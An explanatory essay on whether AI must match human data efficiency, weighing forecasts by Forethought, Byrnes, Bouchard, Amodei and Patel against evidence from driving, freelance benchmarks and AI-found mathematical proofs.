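A person becomes a competent adult on about 200 million tokens of language, so it must be possible to learn from that little. If the brain is a physical system and a computer can imitate how it learns, AI can in principle become just as data-efficient. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a post from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls people a "proof-of-concept" for this. The small size of the genome supports the argument, because the instructions for building such a learner must be fairly short.

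Something can be possible and still take a long time to find. People could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. Neuroscientists can study the brain directly, but they haven't yet identified its learning rule.

Forethought expects AI to do most of the searching for a more data-efficient learning algorithm. On this view, companies first automate AI research. The AI researchers then improve AI software, which makes them better researchers, in a feedback loop called a software intelligence explosion. One result would be an algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. Companies would develop it on digital tasks, but it should carry over to other work, because learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. The AlphaZero algorithm, for example, mastered both chess and Go, although a network that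 has learned chess can't play Go.

AI systems doing AI research would themselves need a lot of data at first. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind them, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs as well as the paper that introduced it. If AI invents something equally important, no such material will exist, and the AI may understand its own invention less well than the technique it replaced. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". AI could write the missing tutorials and examples, but that would take time and computing. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, but accepts that they might first significantly delay the automation of AI research.

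### How long the gap would take to close

If data efficiency improves by a constant factor every year, the time needed to close the gap is:

years = log(gap) / log(yearly factor)

At threefold a year, for example, a thousandfold gap closes in a little over six years, since six years give a factor of 729.

| Yearly improvement | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | 100,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18 years | 26 years | 44 years |
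| 3 times | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |

A 100,000-fold gap at the end of 2026 would close in 2031 at the fastest of these rates and around 2070 at the slowest. The date therefore depends more on the rate, which nobody has measured, than on the size of the gap.

The threefold and tenfold figures resemble published estimates of "algorithmic progress", but those estimates measure savings in computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The estimates it collects run from 1.1 to 300.

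Reducing the computing a model needs doesn't necessarily reduce the data it needs. For example, a mixture-of-experts model that uses half as many parameters on each token can halve the computing and still need just as much text. Averaging several networks reduces the text needed but takes more computing, so it would appear as a step backward in these estimates.

Much of the measured saving doesn't come from new ideas either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than tenfold in total. The biggest gains came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage grows with scale. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company would therefore appear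 to have made algorithmic progress if it only trained a larger transformer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the gain that doesn't depend on scale at about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year.

Better text accounts for another large share, as Beren Millidge argues from experience in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Without better text, the gain in Patel and Han's experiments was only a factor of 1.24 a year. Better text can let a model reach the same score with fewer tokens, but the model doesn't learn more from a given page.

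Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, reaches a similarly low figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026. He thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have raised computing efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He roughly divides the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from engineering and 5 from better learning algorithms. A fivefold gain over seven years is about 26% a year. If data efficiency improved only that fast, closing even a thousandfold gap would take 30 years.

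Two results from 2026 come closer to measuring what the calculation needs. qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that the slowrun contest produced a tenfold saving in data within a few weeks. An ensemble of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. This is a real gain in data efficiency, but it is weak evidence of the yearly rate because it is a single jump from an easy starting point.

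The other result concerns how fast agents improve at a task while they work on it. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave AI agents 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games. The agents worked for at least 12 hours on each and received feedback as they went. Their average score followed a simple curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the highest score the agent would ever reach, and t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway to that score. The exponent β sets how abruptly the score improves. With a ceiling of 60 points, a t_mid of three hours and β = 1, an agent would have 15 points after one hour, 30 after three and 48 after twelve.

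*EdgeBench* found that learning speed doubled about every three months among models released since September 2025, a sixteenfold increase per year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gap would close in a little over four years. However, the trend is less than a year old, and *EdgeBench* measures learning per hour, so an agent that makes more attempts an hour can improve faster without learning more from each one. The trend is still relevant because one long run worked better than several fresh starts, which means the agents were using their experience and not just trying repeatedly.

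### The substitution argument

AI may not have to close the data gap. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Training that person would be pointless because one developer can work on only one project at a time, but training a model that way can be worthwhile because copies of it can work in billions of sessions.

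For jobs that many people do, a company can afford to train a model extremely inefficiently. Suppose it costs $100,000 to train a person for a job and $1 billion to train a model. The model's training costs the same per worker as a person's once it does the work of 10,000 people, and only $1,000 per worker once it does the work of a million.

An AI that learns less efficiently than people still needs enough data to learn a job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. If a person needs three years to learn the job, that is enough for an AI that needs 100 times as much data as a person. An AI that needs 100,000 times as much would need 300,000 years of recordings, which would take about a million people four months to make.

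Companies may also refuse to share their records, because what an AI learns from one firm could help that firm's competitors. Forethought expects AI developers to offer very high prices for the records, or to train a private model for each firm. A private model would learn more slowly than one trained on many firms' records.

The argument fails where no large dataset can exist. Some jobs are held by only one person, and an AI would have to learn them by following that person around. Other work changes before anyone can collect enough examples, as in a new scientific field. Here, a person who learns from a few experiences keeps an advantage, however much computing the AI has. So unless researchers close the data gap, it bears on whether AI can match people at everything, as well as when.

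AI companies can shrink this category by training models so broadly that an unfamiliar task resembles something the models have already learned. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how much this will shrink the category.

### A real puzzle that may not matter

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that people learn from far less text than models do. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he called this "a genuine puzzle" but guessed that it "probably doesn't matter". He placed pretraining between human evolution and human learning because a model, unlike a baby, starts from random weights. He also said that trained models are very good at learning from material in a long prompt, which can contain a million tokens.

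At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens is about 375 hours of language, or nine working weeks. A million-token prompt could hold a new employee's first two months of conversations and documents. But the model would have to learn from them without changing its weights, and after those two months it would need a longer prompt or some way to store what it had learned.

Patel asked why companies build so many practice environments if models can already learn on the job. Amodei answered that he expects reinforcement learning to generalize as companies add more kinds of tasks, so the aim isn't to teach every skill. OpenAI's early language models improved in the same way. The first GPT model trained on a narrow range of writing and generalized poorly, while GPT-2 trained on text from across the internet and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as a list of house sizes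 and prices.

Amodei gave a 90% chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining doubt did not involve the data gap. It was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Patel is less sure that broad training will be enough. He expects AI to master common office tasks but thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he says he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in June 2026. He also notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI has had millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't do complex, open-ended work with one.

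Samuel Knoche, who wrote the LessWrong post discussed earlier, argues that most of the data gap is only apparent, and that much of it comes from comparing experienced people with untrained networks and from companies' preference for small models and abundant text. He thinks the techniques still needed won't be very exotic. They include models of the world in which an AI can practice, better use of old experience and ways to keep learning after release. Most would save data by using more computation. He also argues that even a permanent hundredfold disadvantage in data efficiency wouldn't prevent rapid automation, because running another copy of a trained model can cost much less than a salary.

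### A missing algorithm and two opposite forecasts

Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, a writer who argues against short AI timelines, both think current methods lack something fundamental. They disagree about what this implies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think and learn about as broadly as a person.

Byrnes expects researchers to discover a far better algorithm, closer to the brain's, that needs little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of the time could run human-level AGI. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) discusses the possibility of a "brain in a box in a basement", a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly with little computing power. He has guessed that one gaming graphics card might even be enough to train such a system from scratch.

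His estimate rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only partly on its data efficiency. He also thinks researchers soon get close to the best efficiency an approach allows, so a new approach could mature quickly. If he is right, the data gap suggests that AI could improve suddenly, and today's spending on data centers would be a poor guide to when that might happen.

Knoche replies that the known ways to save data take more computing. He estimates that training AGI would take at least 1,000 times the computing that the best consumer graphics card can supply. The evidence so far supports him, since slowrun's tenfold saving in data required an ensemble of ten large models. But that evidence comes from variations on current methods, and Byrnes is talking about a method nobody has found.

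Bouchard concluded that AGI is a long way off, and in October 2025 put the chance of it arriving within seven years at less than 0.1%. Bouchard argued that language models cope badly with novelty, that nobody knows what will replace them, and that even a replacement discovered soon would be very unlikely to mature by 2032. Bouchard defines AGI as having at least human data efficiency, so by that definition substitution cannot produce AGI, however much work it automates.

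Byrnes answered that seven years is long enough for a new approach to go from obscurity to dominance, as large language models did between 2018 and 2025. A new approach would also start with much more hardware and better software. Bouchard replied, correctly, that those seven years had not produced AGI, but this doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%. That much confidence would require knowing that no suitable method is close to discovery, which a large data gap can't show.

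### Driving

Driving is the standard example of the data gap. Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's robotaxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, which is 450,000 times as far. But that ratio overstates how much driving the cars needed to learn, since most of those miles came after they could drive. The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Patel thinks the gap is still at least a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold even when those years are counted.

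Byrnes proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours behind the wheel. He says no existing algorithm would then drive like a person, and that if one could, somebody would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla have done. Knoche thinks the size of the car's computer is part of the problem. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while the brain has some 3,000 times as many synapses. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the program that learned Atari games from two hours of play, could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. That is far less than Waymo's experience, but hundreds of times what a teenager gets.

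Waymo's cars, which provide more than half a million rides a week, appear to be safer than human drivers despite the data gap. In Waymo's own analysis, described in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence for the substitution argument, at least on the roads where Waymo operates.

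The setbacks of 2026 show its limits. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Most new drivers would understand what the patrol cars were doing even if they had never seen it before. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It said that nobody was hurt. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports two recalls, one of them still without a fix.

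These failures fit Patel's view that unusual situations are harder for AI than common ones. They also support Bouchard's objection that safety is only part of competence, since a parked car never causes a crash. Bouchard's further claim that the technology "simply can't do the job" is hard to maintain when the cars give half a million paid rides a week. We can't tell from this whether the cars need a better algorithm, as Byrnes thinks, or mainly a larger computer.

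### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test and reported a top score of 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21%.

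This is a serious problem for Bouchard's forecast, which included no rapid improvement in AI agents. It supports Amodei and Patel, who both expected AI to learn common kinds of paid work without learning from as little data as people do. Freelance projects differ in their details but are usually of a familiar type, so the test doesn't settle their disagreement about truly unusual problems. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement came from broader generalization and how much from buying examples of similar work. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

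### Mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a better test of novelty, because no training set contains the answers. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a computer-checkable version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result implies two other famous conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. In December, Anthropic posted a paper in which its model Claude constructed a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how Anthropic's researchers and computer proof checkers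 confirmed the counterexample.

According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). These proofs show that a data-hungry learner can produce original work of the highest difficulty. They are the clearest evidence against the idea that AI has to match human data efficiency before it can outpace people at anything intellectually demanding. Bouchard said in 2025 that if someone could tell a language model to read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs, and it succeeded, that would count as a novel idea. The proofs meet that condition.

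But mathematics is unusually favorable to AI. It has a huge written literature, and a computer can check a proof, so a model can practice on an enormous number of problems and get reliable feedback. Amodei's doubt was about tasks without such checks, so the proofs don't resolve it. No one has shown that these models learned from less data than earlier ones, so the proofs also aren't evidence for or against Byrnes's claim that a much more efficient algorithm exists, or Bouchard's view that AI with human data efficiency is far off.

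The proofs make the existence argument somewhat stronger. Its weak point was that a method can exist without anyone finding it soon, and AI has now found several things that mathematicians had sought for decades. Searching for a learning algorithm is slower, though, because a proof checker gives a definite answer with little computation, while a new algorithm may need an expensive training run to show whether it works. An algorithm that succeeds in a small network can also fail in a large one.
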